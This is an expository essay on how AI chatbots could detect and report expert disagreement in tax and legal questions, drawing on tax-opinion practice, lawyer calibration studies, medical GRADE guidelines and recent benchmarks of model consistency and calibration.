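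A chatbot could quote the official tax-shelter rules for taxpayers word for word and still give an outdated answer. The regulation on substantial understatements, in a copy current to August 2026, still lets an individual avoid the penalty with substantial authority plus a reasonable belief that the position was more likely than not correct. But Congress changed the statute in 2004, and the regulation does not reflect the change. The IRS's instructions give reasonable cause as the only way to avoid the penalty for tax years ending after October 22, 2004.

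### When no reading passes 50%

Rothman describes a transaction that a court could characterize in three ways. An adviser gives the first two a 30% chance each and the third 40%. The adviser may be quite sure that the third is the most likely but still can't call it "more likely than not". Advisers also disagree about close calls between only two readings. Some reason that one of the two must be above 50%, so an opinion is always possible. Others, including Rothman, think the authorities sometimes give no basis for choosing, and that the adviser can then only say "I just don't know." Rothman seems right about this. An AI system that offers "the most likely reading" should at least make clear whether it means 40% or 60%, since a 40% reading is probably wrong.

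A US accounting rule, ASC 740-10, requires a company to decide how much of a disputed tax saving to count in its financial statements before the dispute is resolved. The rule, which Rothman discusses under its earlier name, FIN 48, turns several possible outcomes into one figure in two steps.

Say a company claims a deduction that cuts its tax by $1 million. In the first step, it assumes that the tax authority will examine the deduction with full knowledge of the facts, and asks whether the deduction is more likely than not to be sustained on its merits. If the company puts the chance at 55%, it goes on to the second step, but at 45% it would stop and count none of the $1 million.

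In the second step, the company lists the amounts it might keep after a settlement, with a probability for each, and adds the probabilities from the top down:

| Amount kept | Chance | Chance of keeping at least this much |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 20% | 20% |
| $800,000 | 25% | 45% |
| $500,000 | 20% | 65% |
| $200,000 | 25% | 90% |
| $0 | 10% | 100% |

The company may count the largest amount whose cumulative probability exceeds 50%, which is $500,000, and it records a liability for the other $500,000. The amount it counts is neither the most likely outcome nor the average, which is $550,000. Small changes in judgment can also change this amount substantially. If the company shifts six percentage points of probability from the $500,000 outcome to the $800,000 one, the chance of keeping at least $800,000 rises to 51%, and the amount it counts rises by $300,000, although the average rises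 by only $18,000.

The method works because more money is always better than less, which gives the outcomes a natural order. Rothman points out that legal readings often have no such order. A reading that moves income from this year to next may help the taxpayer in one year and hurt them in the other, and a reading that suits one partner in a business may hurt another. An adviser can't add up the chances of "this reading or anything better" without knowing what counts as better for the person asking.

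### Reasoned opinions

A formal tax opinion states its grade at the end of a longer argument. Hall and Cummings (2022), in *Tax Opinion Procedures and Policies*, divide the document into an introduction, a statement of facts and assumptions, a legal analysis and a conclusion. The second part deals with missing facts by listing what the client has represented and what the lawyer is assuming. The conclusion holds only if those things are true. In the legal analysis, the lawyer applies the authorities on both sides to the facts and explains why one side is stronger and by how much. Wood LLP acknowledges that clients may prefer a one-sided letter but advises including the unfavorable authorities.

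Rothman notes that lawyers often deliver "will" opinions in a short form that states only the conclusion, presumably because several pages of reasoning would add nothing. When an opinion has to persuade a company's auditors that a doubtful position is more likely than not correct, it carries more weight if it gives reasons. Business lawyers outside tax also give reasons when the law is unsettled. For example, when a company sells its loans to a separate entity, investors want to know whether a bankruptcy court would respect the sale. Precedent rarely settles that, so the lawyers write what they call a reasoned opinion. A chatbot could sensibly follow this practice by answering settled questions in a sentence and saving the analysis for contested ones.

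Law firms usually have a second lawyer check an opinion. Hall and Cummings report a survey of fellows of the American College of Tax Counsel in which 70 of 76 respondents said their firm had a formal policy for reviewing opinions. At 55 of 75 firms, at least two partners had to approve. Only 3 of 74 varied the approval requirements by grade, so at nearly all of them a "will" opinion needed the same approval as one that barely reached "more likely than not". A second partner may catch an overconfident grade, but shares the firm's interest in keeping the client.

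Tax advisers have also tried putting a warning on everything. In 2004 the Treasury imposed heavy requirements on many kinds of written tax advice, but advisers could often avoid them by stating that nobody could rely on the advice to escape penalties, so lawyers began adding that sentence to every email. Schreiber (2014) reports that the Treasury later removed the provisions behind the disclaimer and that the IRS expected the habit to stop. A reader who sees the same warning under every message can't tell which advice is shaky. When a tax preparer relies on having advised the client about disclosure, a general disclaimer isn't enough under the preparer rules, and the advice must address the particular position and the client's own facts.

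### How well lawyers forecast their own cases

Researchers can score a lawyer's forecasts without repeating any case. They collect all the cases to which the lawyer gave a 70% chance and count how many succeeded. If about 70% did, and the same holds at other levels of confidence, the lawyer is well calibrated. This method counters Rothman's further objection to percentages, that probability means little when no case ever repeats.

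For *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked 481 American lawyers, each with a case heading for trial, to state the minimum result they would count as a success and estimate their chance of achieving it. In the end, 44% fell short of their own minimum. The lawyers were overconfident as a group, and those with more years in practice were no better calibrated. Asking some of them to write down reasons they might fail, a standard remedy for overconfidence, did not help.

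In *Let's Not Make a Deal* (2008), Randall Kiser and colleagues compared rejected settlement offers with trial results, rather than using lawyers' stated confidence, in 2,054 California cases that went to trial after both sides had turned down a settlement. In 61% of the cases the plaintiff did no better at trial than the defendant's last offer, and in 24% the defendant did no better than the plaintiff's last demand. Defendants' mistakes were rarer but cost far more, about $1.1 million on average compared with $43,000 for plaintiffs. These figures overstate how often lawyers misjudge cases in general, because disputes that both sides judged well mostly settled and never entered the sample. Clients also have a say in refusing an offer, so some of the mistakes may not be their lawyers'.

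Part of the trouble is probably that lawyers take sides. Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of students the same file on a motorcycle accident and asked them to predict the judge's award. Students playing the plaintiff predicted about $18,600 more than their opponents when they learned their roles before reading the file, but only about $6,900 more when they learned them afterwards. A chatbot has no client, but it usually gets only one party's account of the dispute, which may have a similar effect.

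None of these studies tested tax opinions, and the results may not carry over. An adviser writing about a planned transaction isn't yet in a dispute and can refuse to give the grade. But the client is paying for a favorable answer and can try another firm if the first refuses. Most opinions stay confidential and most of the positions never reach a court, so it would be hard to check whether "should" opinions succeed 70% of the time.

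### Strength, success and the chance of a challenge

The strength of a position is how well the authorities support it. The chance of winning also depends on the judge, what each side can prove and how well each side argues. A couple who argued the Paschalls' reading of the law with a lawyer and expert witnesses might have a somewhat higher chance of winning than the Paschalls did, although the authorities would be the same.

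An accurate forecast of a court's decision may contain no legal reasoning that a user could check, put in a letter to the IRS or apply to slightly different facts. Theodore Ruger and colleagues (2004) built a statistical model to forecast the US Supreme Court's decisions in its 2002 term from six basic facts about each case, such as which appeals court it came from and what kind of party had brought it. The model took no account of the legal arguments, but it predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, while a group of legal experts, mostly professors, predicted 59%.

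The chance that a tax position will be challenged is separate from the chance that it is correct. A position might have a 40% chance of success if the IRS contests it, on a kind of return that the agency examines once in fifty times. If an examiner would always spot the issue, the taxpayer's chance of losing is 0.02 × 0.6, or 1.2%. A chatbot could truthfully tell the user that there is a 98.8% chance of keeping the money, and the user might well conclude that the position is sound, even though it is more likely wrong than right.

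Under US rules, the chance of an audit does not affect whether a tax position has substantial authority or a reasonable basis. The Treasury's practice rules, reproduced by FindLaw, also bar advisers from considering that chance when they evaluate a tax question in writing. If the chance of an audit counted, a budget cut that reduced IRS audits would strengthen every position without any change in the law. An AI system that grades tax positions should follow the same rule. If a user asks how often the IRS examines returns, the system should answer from published statistics, in a separate sentence from the grade.

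### Two scales in medicine

Many panels that write clinical guidelines use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which an international group of researchers began developing in 2000. A panel using GRADE grades the evidence and the advice separately.

The first grade is the certainty of the evidence, meaning how confident the panel is in the estimated effects of a treatment or test. It can be high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from studies that only observe patients usually starts at low. The panel lowers the grade if the studies had serious flaws, contradicted one another, involved different patients or outcomes from those in question, or were too small to give a precise estimate. It also lowers the grade if it suspects that unfavorable results went unpublished. A very large effect can raise it.

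The second grade is the strength of the recommendation, which is either strong or conditional (some panels say "weak" or "qualified"). To set it, panels weigh the certainty of the evidence, the balance of benefits and harms, how much patients differ in what they care about, and often the cost. A strong recommendation means that nearly all informed patients would want the treatment, while a conditional one means that most would but many would not.

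The American Cancer Society used this system for the 2015 mammogram guideline described earlier. Its recommendation that women have regular mammograms from the age of 45 is strong, which means the panel expects almost all women in that group to accept. Its advice that women of 40 to 44 should have the opportunity to start is qualified, which means the panel expects well-informed women to decide differently, depending partly on how much they mind a false alarm. The society also marked its advice on yearly screening between 45 and 54 as qualified, so its disagreement with the Preventive Services Task Force is partly about a choice on which it expected women to differ. A chatbot that reports only that one group recommends screening every year and the other every two years makes the disagreement look greater than it is.

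The two grades can also diverge. Trials may leave little doubt that a drug prevents a few strokes and causes a few serious bleeds, but the recommendation would still be conditional because patients differ in how much they fear each. In an emergency, a panel may strongly recommend a treatment on poor evidence because waiting could be fatal. For example, when a patient taking the blood thinner warfarin has a bleed in the brain, doctors reverse the drug's effect at once. GRADE's developers meant strong recommendations on poor evidence to be rare, but Paul Alexander and colleagues (2014) found that 160 of 289 strong recommendations in World Health Organization guidelines rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. Some of those were probably justified, but a patient shouldn't assume that a strong recommendation has strong evidence behind it.

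Tax advisers have no counterpart to the first scale. A "more likely than not" opinion might rest on one recent trial-court ruling or on a dozen appeals decisions that lean slightly one way. An opinion based on the single ruling could become untenable next month, while one based on the dozen decisions probably won't. On legal questions too, an AI system could report separately which way the authorities point and how much authority there is.

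### Outward signs of a contest

Grading a position takes an expert at least several hours, so researchers who need hundreds of contested questions look for signs of disagreement in the existing public records of courts and panels. One such sign is the split decision, a ruling from which at least one judge dissents. The judges are competent and have the same facts and briefs on the same day, so missing facts or outdated sources cannot easily explain their disagreement.

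But many contested questions never produce a dissent. A single judge decided *Paschall*, as in most trials, so no one could dissent. In the trampoline case, no one dissented because the court never had to decide what "landscaping" means. Lee Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner found in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (2011) that judges dissented in about 3% of federal appeals court decisions, compared with about 60% at the Supreme Court. Much of the gap reflects the cases themselves, since appeals courts must hear hopeless appeals and the Supreme Court picks hard cases. They also argue that appeals judges hold back because a dissent takes work and irritates colleagues they will sit with for years.

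A dissent can also make a question look more contested than it is. It may concern a side issue, such as whether the court should have heard the case, or come from a judge who rejects a precedent that everyone else accepts. It can also be out of date. The three dissenting votes in *Bostock* show that the meaning of "sex" in the 1964 law was contested until 2020, but lower courts now have to follow the majority. A researcher who labels that question "contested" because of the vote will mark down an AI system for correctly reporting current law.

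A conflict between appeals courts is usually better evidence, because whole courts have taken a position and the later ones have normally read the earlier opinions. But a conflict takes years to develop and requires someone in each region to have enough at stake to appeal. A question worth $300 to each of a million taxpayers may never get that far. The user's location also matters, as in the Kalshi dispute, but the regulation on substantial authority mostly ignores location when weighing court cases, except that a controlling precedent from the taxpayer's own appeals court is enough by itself to establish substantial authority. A taxpayer whose own appeals court has rejected a position can therefore still count another region's favorable decision towards avoiding a penalty, but will probably still owe the tax.

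In medicine, the nearest sign of a contested question is disagreement between guidelines. It is easy to spot, but guidelines also disagree for other reasons. One panel may have written before a major trial and the other after it, or one may have had older or sicker patients in mind. Comparing dates and patient groups rules out many of these false signs. Agreement is harder to interpret, because panels often rely on the same few studies. If four societies recommend a drug based on one large trial, a flaw in that trial would undermine all four recommendations.

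## A model's own uncertainty and disagreement among experts

Court records and guidelines reveal some disputes, but a chatbot answering a tax question may not have access to either. The model's own uncertainty would be a convenient substitute if it could show that experts disagree. Researchers mainly measure that uncertainty by repeating the question, rewording it, putting it to several models, or asking the model how confident it is.

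Each of these measures model uncertainty, which has more than one cause. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates uncertainty in the question or the data from uncertainty caused by gaps in what a model has learned. Better training or a web search can fill a gap. But even a perfect model could not answer "What is the capital of this country?" without knowing which country the user means. Expert disagreement also lies in the question, because the Jarretts' claim would still be unresolved for a model that had read every tax case. A wavering answer can look the same whatever its cause.

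### Repeating the question

Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme ran the first large test of this kind on legal questions in 2025. They condensed 500 split decisions into the facts, the two parties' arguments and the question of which party should win. They then put each question 20 times, in identical words, to versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. The most consistent model gave differing answers on 10.6% of the questions, and the least consistent did so on 50.4%.

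They had set the temperature to zero, but answers can vary even then. Companies process many users' requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which a chip adds up long lists of numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different total. That difference is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and one changed word early in an answer can change which side the model says should win. The model's answer can therefore vary even when the legal question is not close.

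Whether a question counts as unstable also depends on the number of runs. If a model favors the same party 95% of the time, the chance that 20 runs all agree is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the question will probably count as unstable. With three runs, the chance that all agree is about 86%.

Each of the 500 questions had divided a panel of judges, yet the most consistent model gave the same answer all 20 times on 89.4% of them. To the extent that a dissent shows the law is really contested, anyone who took this consistency as a sign of settled law would have been wrong about nearly all of those questions.

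Most of the instability seems to be peculiar to each model. If the questions themselves caused it, the three models should also have wavered on the same ones, but they mostly did not. The correlations between their stability scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even at 0.18, one model's stability accounts for only about 3% of the variation in another's (0.18 squared). These figures may understate the link, since 20 runs give only a rough estimate of stability and the set contained no settled questions for contrast. Without settled questions, the study also can't show whether models waver more on contested ones.

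The models also agreed with one another more often than with the courts. This suggests that they share tendencies, perhaps from similar training text, and that those tendencies are a poor guide to what lawyers think. It doesn't prove that the models were wrong, because a court's majority can be wrong when its judges split.

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. An article in the National Law Review reports a test in which four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, were asked the same legal questions repeatedly, and concludes that one can't assume consistent answers. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, although they were studying something else. They gave ten current models the facts and the central yes-or-no question of 110 US Supreme Court cases that had a dissenting opinion. The models gave the Court's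 answer 90.88% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 100 of the 110 cases in each of three runs, though not necessarily the same 100.

Zheng and colleagues attribute this mostly to memorization of the rulings. Memorizing a ruling is not a flaw, since the Court's answer is now the law. But a model that is steady because it has memorized who won will be just as steady on a 5–4 decision as on an 8–1 decision.

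### Rewording the question

Rewording a question without changing its meaning shouldn't change the answer. Grimmelmann and colleagues reversed one model's usual verdict on the trampoline by opening with a casually worded question. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on a much larger scale, putting each of 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts to 15 models in nine formats. In one scenario, an accident damages a driver's GPS device, and the model has to say whether the device is a car "accessory" that the policy covers. The formats included "is he covered, yes or no?", the same question with "no or yes?", and "do you disagree that he is covered?"

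Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same verdict in all nine formats. Some of the formats, such as disagreeing with a negative statement, would confuse people too. But even without the four formats whose verdicts most often differed from the rest, the answers were unanimous only 33% of the time. GPT-4 was more consistent than most models, giving the same verdict in at least eight of the nine formats on 68 of the 138 scenarios.

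This rules out the simplest version of the idea, at least for these models, because a signal that appears on more than 99% of questions can't pick out the contested ones. A steady answer isn't reassuring either. In the plain yes-or-no format, three of the models gave the same verdict on all 138 scenarios, and the paper compares such models to stopped clocks.

The study also allows a more direct test, because about 30 people had judged each scenario in earlier research. If a model's probabilities tracked human disagreement, a scenario that split people evenly would get a probability near 50%. GPT-4 in the plain format came closest, with probabilities that accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought the loss was covered. With a cut-off chosen after seeing the human answers, these probabilities predicted the majority view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing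 "covered". On one claim for water damage, GPT-4 rated "covered" 85 percentage points more probable than "not covered", but only 17% of people thought the loss was covered.

A 60% match is better than nothing, but the comparison was with lay people. Their answers suit a study of ordinary meaning but show little about whether a model can detect disagreement among insurance lawyers. Purushothama and colleagues mostly chose models with little training beyond the first stage, to test Judge Newsom's suggestion that a vast amount of text is enough to teach a model ordinary usage. Current chatbots have had far more training after that stage and may be more robust.

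### Asking several models

Comparing models looks more promising, since models from different companies might make different mistakes. The best support comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers studies where people followed written instructions to sort texts into categories. Models disagreed with each other much more on texts that had divided the human annotators than on texts where the annotators were unanimous. The paper concludes that much of the disagreement comes from unclear texts or instructions rather than from flaws in particular models.

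Interpreting a statute is a different task from sorting texts, and agreement between models is much less informative than disagreement. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026), three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar examination, using the same question, reference answer and official grading rules.

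The examiners and the models broadly agreed on ten of the essays. The examiners disagreed about answers to a question on when a company is bound by its director's actions. Some candidates reached the right conclusion but cited only the general section of the code and left out the exception that decided the case. The grading rules don't specify whether such an answer has "unusable" reasoning, which earns at most 1 point out of 10, or "good" reasoning, which earns 7 or 8. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 scored them in or near the majority's range and three gave scores between the two ranges. Only one, a small model called GPT-5.4 Nano, came close to the strict examiner's scores, and it didn't do so consistently.

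The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when graders disagree systematically. Across all 15 essays, alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three leading models. Someone who saw only the models' grades would have concluded that the rules were clear.

The study is small, and the minority is one examiner on one question. That strict examiner may be unusual. Still, the grading rules leave the point open, and the strict reading is easy to defend, because a lawyer who misses the deciding exception has got the right answer by luck. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also point out that the usual way of choosing an AI grader makes the problem worse. Developers pick the model that agrees most with a panel of humans, so a model that took the minority reading would be rejected.

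If models give different answers, that is a reason to check whether experts disagree too, but matching answers don't necessarily mean the question is settled, because the models may all have learned the more popular interpretation.

### Asking for a confidence level

A percentage would be the easiest signal for users to read. Such percentages, like lawyers' forecasts, are usually tested for calibration. Researchers summarize calibration in one number, the expected calibration error. They group the answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's size. If a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 42 right, that group has a gap of 20 points. If it gives another 40 at 60% and gets 24 right, that group has no gap. The first group holds 60% of the answers, so the calibration error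 is 0.6 × 0.20, or 0.12.

Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* that calibration was much worse where experts had disagreed. They studied passages in which a French court may have applied an article of the Civil Code without naming it. Two legal experts judged 1,015 pairs of passage and article and disagreed on 339, and a third expert broke the ties. The best system's calibration error was 0.30 on the disputed pairs and 0.15 on the others. That system was a classifier built from four language models and trained for this one task, so the figures don't carry over directly to chatbots.

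In one disputed passage, a court called the copy of a credit offer only "a beginning of proof in writing", a phrase that also appears in article 1361. One expert thought the court was applying the article. The other two disagreed because consumer credit has its own code. The classifier predicted with 87% confidence that the court was applying the article.

The paper's title slightly overstates the result. Two-thirds of the classifier's false alarms (45 of 66) fell on disputed pairs. These made up only a third of the collection, but more than half of the pairs where a false alarm was possible, because the tie-breaking expert nearly always answered no. A fairer comparison is the false alarm rate among pairs where the final answer was no, which was 14.3% for disputed pairs and 8.4% for undisputed ones. That is a real difference, but the classifier was still right about most of the disputed pairs.

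A deeper problem with using calibration here is that it requires an answer key. Suppose tax lawyers split 60 to 40 on each of 100 questions, and the key always contains the majority's answer. A model that gives the majority reading with 60% confidence matches the split among lawyers exactly. All 100 of its answers count as correct, though, so its calibration error is 0.40. A model that gives the same answers with 100% confidence gets a perfect score. This doesn't explain away the French classifier's result, because that model was too confident in answers that its key counted as wrong. But a developer who trains a chatbot to be well calibrated against a key that contains only majority answers will train it to hide disputes among experts.

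Confidence can also be high when there is no dispute and the model is just wrong. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested whether models could identify a case's holding, meaning what the court decided. Each model read a passage from a court opinion that cited the case, then picked the holding from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from elsewhere and made "none of these" the right answer. Six chatbot-style models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. In a pilot with 1,000 items, the stated confidence of GPT-6 Luna, a low-priced OpenAI model, averaged 0.91 when it picked a holding and none of those listed was correct.

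These questions were not contested, since a competent lawyer with access to the cited case would have answered "none of these". But a user who sees "91% confident" can't tell whether the answer is a settled rule, one side of a dispute or a plain mistake.

The figure was still of some use, since Demir found that discarding answers below 90% confidence removed many of the wrong picks. Liu and colleagues distinguish calibration from ranking, which is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. A model can rank its answers well even if all its percentages are too high. But finding the right cut-off requires questions with known answers, and contested questions don't have them.

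### When models choose "hard to say"

The best evidence that current models express more uncertainty where people disagree comes from another part of the study by Zheng and colleagues. Three annotators with legal training read 220 Supreme Court opinions and answered 14 questions about the legal philosophy behind each, such as whether the author followed a law's text or its purpose. Models then answered the same questions. Both could pick either side or "unknown/hard to say". Every model chose "hard to say" more often when the annotators had split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three had given different answers.

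So the models expressed doubt where experts disagreed, which the tests of repetition and rewording had not shown. They also had an explicit way to express it, whereas the yes-or-no question about who should win didn't allow for doubt. A chatbot that is allowed to answer "lawyers disagree about this" has at least some chance of saying so when it's true.

I would be a mistake to read too much into the result, however.

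The "hard to say" option covered opinions that gave no evidence as well as those that gave conflicting evidence. When three annotators give three different answers to a question with three options, one of them must have picked it. A model that chose it whenever the opinion did not address a topic would produce much the same pattern without detecting any dispute. The annotators were also describing what a judge had written, which is easier than deciding what the law requires.

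The strongest models were also more inclined to take a side. For most models, the most common mismatch with an annotator was that the model chose "hard to say" and the annotator took a side. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the most common mismatch was that the model and the annotator took opposite sides.

### Settled or contested, stable or unstable

Suppose a chatbot treats instability in its own answers as a sign that a question is contested. It receives 1,000 tax and legal questions, of which 900 are settled and 100 contested. Its answers are unstable on 10% of the settled questions and 40% of the contested ones, which is a much stronger link between instability and dispute than anyone has demonstrated.

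| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Settled** | 810 questions, such as whether a gain on selling coins is taxable | 90 questions, such as whether "substantial authority" still protects an individual's tax shelter from a penalty |
| **Contested** | 60 questions, such as when to tax staking rewards from one's own equipment | 40 questions, such as whether state betting laws apply to Kalshi's sports contracts |

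If the chatbot adds "experts disagree" to every unstable answer, it will add it to 130 answers and be right about 40 of them, or 31%. It will also present 60 of the 100 contested questions as settled.

The model's answer to the tax-shelter question could be unstable because it has read both the 2004 statute and the regulation that nobody updated to match it. The statute controls, so a warning about expert disagreement would be false, and the user needs the model to look up the current law. The answer to the question about staking equipment could be stable despite the dispute, because the IRS's ruling and the many articles that repeat it outweigh everything else in the training text. This is the most dangerous of the four boxes because nothing in the model's behavior reveals the dispute. Nanda, Marcos and Veiga (2026) argue that a system does something worse than give imperfect information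 when it resolves a contested legal question without signaling that it has made a choice.

Even the Kalshi box does not protect an ordinary user, who sees only one run instead of twenty and gets a firm answer that might have been the opposite a minute later.

Better models could make this signal weaker. Suppose a new version is unstable on only 2% of the settled questions and 10% of the contested ones. The chatbot now adds its warning 28 times, 10 of them correctly, and misses 90 of the 100 disputes. The new version does better on what most tests measure, but its instability reveals fewer disputes than before.

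### Telling a dispute from a gap in knowledge

One approach is to first rule out other causes of uncertainty that are easier to detect. To detect missing facts, Liu and colleagues describe a method in which a program writes several clarified versions of a question and compares the answers. The method uses entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread across the possible answers. With two possible answers, entropy is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when one is certain.

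Suppose a user asks whether rewards that arrived in December count as this year's income, but doesn't say whether they could be sold before January. The model gives 95% probability to "yes" if they could and to "no" if they couldn't. Averaged over the two cases, the answer is 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while the entropy within each case is about 0.29 bits. The missing fact therefore accounts for the other 0.71 bits, and the model should ask for it. If the model had stayed at 50/50 in both cases, asking would not have helped, and the uncertainty would come from either disagreement among experts or the model's ignorance.

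Checking each claim against a source catches some of the errors caused by a model's ignorance. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for judging legal answers by whether authority supports them. One of its test questions is whether the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* still governs constitutional challenges to abortion restrictions in 2026. The Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, but a model with old information might answer yes every time, whatever the wording. Searching for the current law would expose the error, but asking the model again would not.

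A second model can do part of the checking. Demir paired Gemini 3.8 Flash with a "decision model", which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Gemini alone chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of items. When Demir accepted its answer only if the decision model chose the same one, the share of wrong holdings fell to 9.4%. But the share of items sent to a person for review even though the correct holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The check also can't show that a question is contested, and if both models choose the same popular reading, it will accept that answer.

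To find disputes, the system also has to search for authority against its answer. If real, current sources support both readings, the question may well be contested. Somebody still has to judge how strong the weaker side is, since a determined search will turn up a supporter for almost anything.

Another method is to paraphrase the rule instead of the question. A person receives income when they gain "dominion and control" over it, which a lawyer might restate as "when you can sell it" or "when nothing stops you doing what you like with it". Alvie Paschall could sell his coins but for a time could not move them to another platform. He had income under the first wording but arguably not under the second. The difference shows that the rule is vague about whether being able to sell is enough, which a confidence score would not reveal.

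Given how easily the insurance verdicts flipped, this method needs a control. The system should apply the same paraphrases to an easy case, such as coins with no restrictions. If the verdict changes there too, the model is reacting to the wording, and the result isn't evidence of a dispute. A lawyer should also check that each paraphrase states the rule fairly, because a careless one misstates the law and suggests a dispute that doesn't exist. The method will also miss disputes that don't depend on a rule's wording, such as two appeals courts reaching opposite results.

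A more ambitious approach is to have the model predict how experts would divide. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) develops this for models that stand in for human graders. Two models might each put the chance that a given expert says yes at 50%, one because it has good reason to predict an even split, and the other because it predicts that experts all agree but can't predict on which answer. Both predictions have an entropy of 1 bit, so entropy alone doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from disagreement among experts or from the model's lack of knowledge.

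The paper separates a model's own uncertainty from disagreement among experts by using existing expert labels to learn how far to trust the model's predictions on each item. It tests the method on dice with known biases, and then on sentence pairs that people had interpreted differently. Ranking the sentence pairs by the model's own uncertainty was a better guide to where more human labels would help than ranking them by total uncertainty, but a simpler rule based on counts did just as well.

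The main obstacle for tax law is a lack of data. The method needs many questions that several experts have each answered independently, and tax lawyers are expensive. Published opinions and commentary are a poor substitute because most people who write about staking represent a client or advocate for a cause.

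## What tests of legal AI show about conflicting authority

Lawyers can judge an answer without knowing how unsure the model was, by checking whether it found the authorities on each side and dealt with the conflict between them. Several recent benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, measure something close to this, although their makers mostly had other aims.

### Research questions that need reconciling

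The most detailed figures come from Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems on US legal research. Practicing lawyers wrote 413 questions, and other lawyers reviewed them. Each question has a reference answer, a list of sources and a rubric listing the points a correct answer must contain. The published scores come from 208 questions that Vals AI keeps private so that developers can't tune their models to them. The systems have up to three hours per question and can search the web and a database of court decisions.

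In one of the public samples, a Virginia trucking company leases two refrigerated trailers through a finance company. The cooling fails, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the trucking company stops paying. Virginia's commercial code doesn't allow this, because a business that accepts goods under this kind of lease must keep paying the finance company whatever happens to the goods. The answer takes several steps to work out, but it is settled, because competent lawyers would all reach it.

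Vals AI flags other questions as "reconciliation". These require the system to compare jurisdictions, weigh agreement against disagreement among courts, resolve conflicting precedents or sort out overlapping sets of rules. Across the 14 models in the breakdown by question type, 20.7% of answers to these questions passed, compared with 28.4% overall. Every model scored lower on the flagged questions than on the rest, by 6 to 17 percentage points. The best of the 14, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 40% of the flagged questions. The breakdown leaves out Claude Opus 5, which led the August 2026 ranking with 55.29% on all questions, so the 20.7% pass rate understates what the best systems can do.

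These pass rates look low partly because an answer passes only if it satisfies every item in its rubric. Under partial credit, which counts the share of points earned, Claude Opus 5 scores 90.58% instead of 55.29%. If a model satisfied each item 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would satisfy every item in a ten-item rubric only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Vals AI defends the strict score by arguing that a partly correct legal answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one, because it may seem sound. That is a good reason in contested cases, where an answer can make nine correct points and still omit the contrary appeals court ruling that the user most needed to know about.

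Strict scoring also makes the gap harder to interpret, because longer rubrics are harder to pass. An answer that reconciles the law of three states probably has to make more points than one that applies a single statute. If an answer has an independent 90% chance of meeting each rubric item, lengthening the rubric from 9 items to 12 lowers the pass rate from 39% to 28%. That drop is about as large as the 11-point gap between flagged and unflagged questions when Vals AI pools the models. Some of the apparent weakness with conflicting authority may therefore come from the difficulty of answering a bigger question completely.

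The flag also covers questions where the law is settled but varies by state, such as when two states treat the same contract clause differently. Even when courts have split, the rubric may only require the answer to report the split. The low scores show that models have trouble assembling authorities that reach different results, but not how often they present one reading of a contested rule as the only one. Measuring that would require counting which rubric items the answers missed.

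Outdated law seems to be a smaller obstacle for systems that can search. On questions about whether a rule still holds or how it has changed, the pooled pass rate was 27.3%, close to the overall figure. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 55% of these questions but only 31% of the reconciliation questions. More searching doesn't reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol used its research tools about 173 times per question and Claude Fable 5 about 40 times, but their overall scores were almost the same.

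Earlier tests mostly checked whether legal AI made things up. The best known is *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), in which Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested research tools sold by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They found false or unsupported statements in 17% to 33% of answers. Some of their questions concerned circuit splits and overturned cases, but the main result concerned general reliability, and the products tested were the 2024 versions.

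### Arguing the side that lost

*COURTREASONER* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI research agents could argue either side of a contested legal question, as a good lawyer usually can. The researchers gave the agents the background and legal question from each of 50 US court opinions, told them which side to support, and had them write the whole legal analysis. Lawyers and paralegals graded each analysis from 0 to 4 on whether the cases it cited were relevant, whether it identified the conditions attached to each rule it borrowed, and whether its arguments were valid.

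In one case, a professor fired from a Nebraska state college asked a court to change its judgment and then appealed. The appeal was late unless that request had stopped the appeal period from running. Under a statute, such requests do, but earlier decisions had held that the statute didn't apply when the court was reviewing someone else's decision. GPT-4o Deep Research argued that the earlier decisions concerned ordinary appeals, whereas the professor had started a separate kind of proceeding. Lawyers call this distinguishing a precedent, and it is one of the main ways they deal with authority that seems to contradict their position.

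Only GPT-4o Deep Research was also tested on arguing for the side that had lost in court, and it scored lower there. For comparison, the table also shows how it scored when it argued for the winning side after the researchers had deleted the least important fact from the case.

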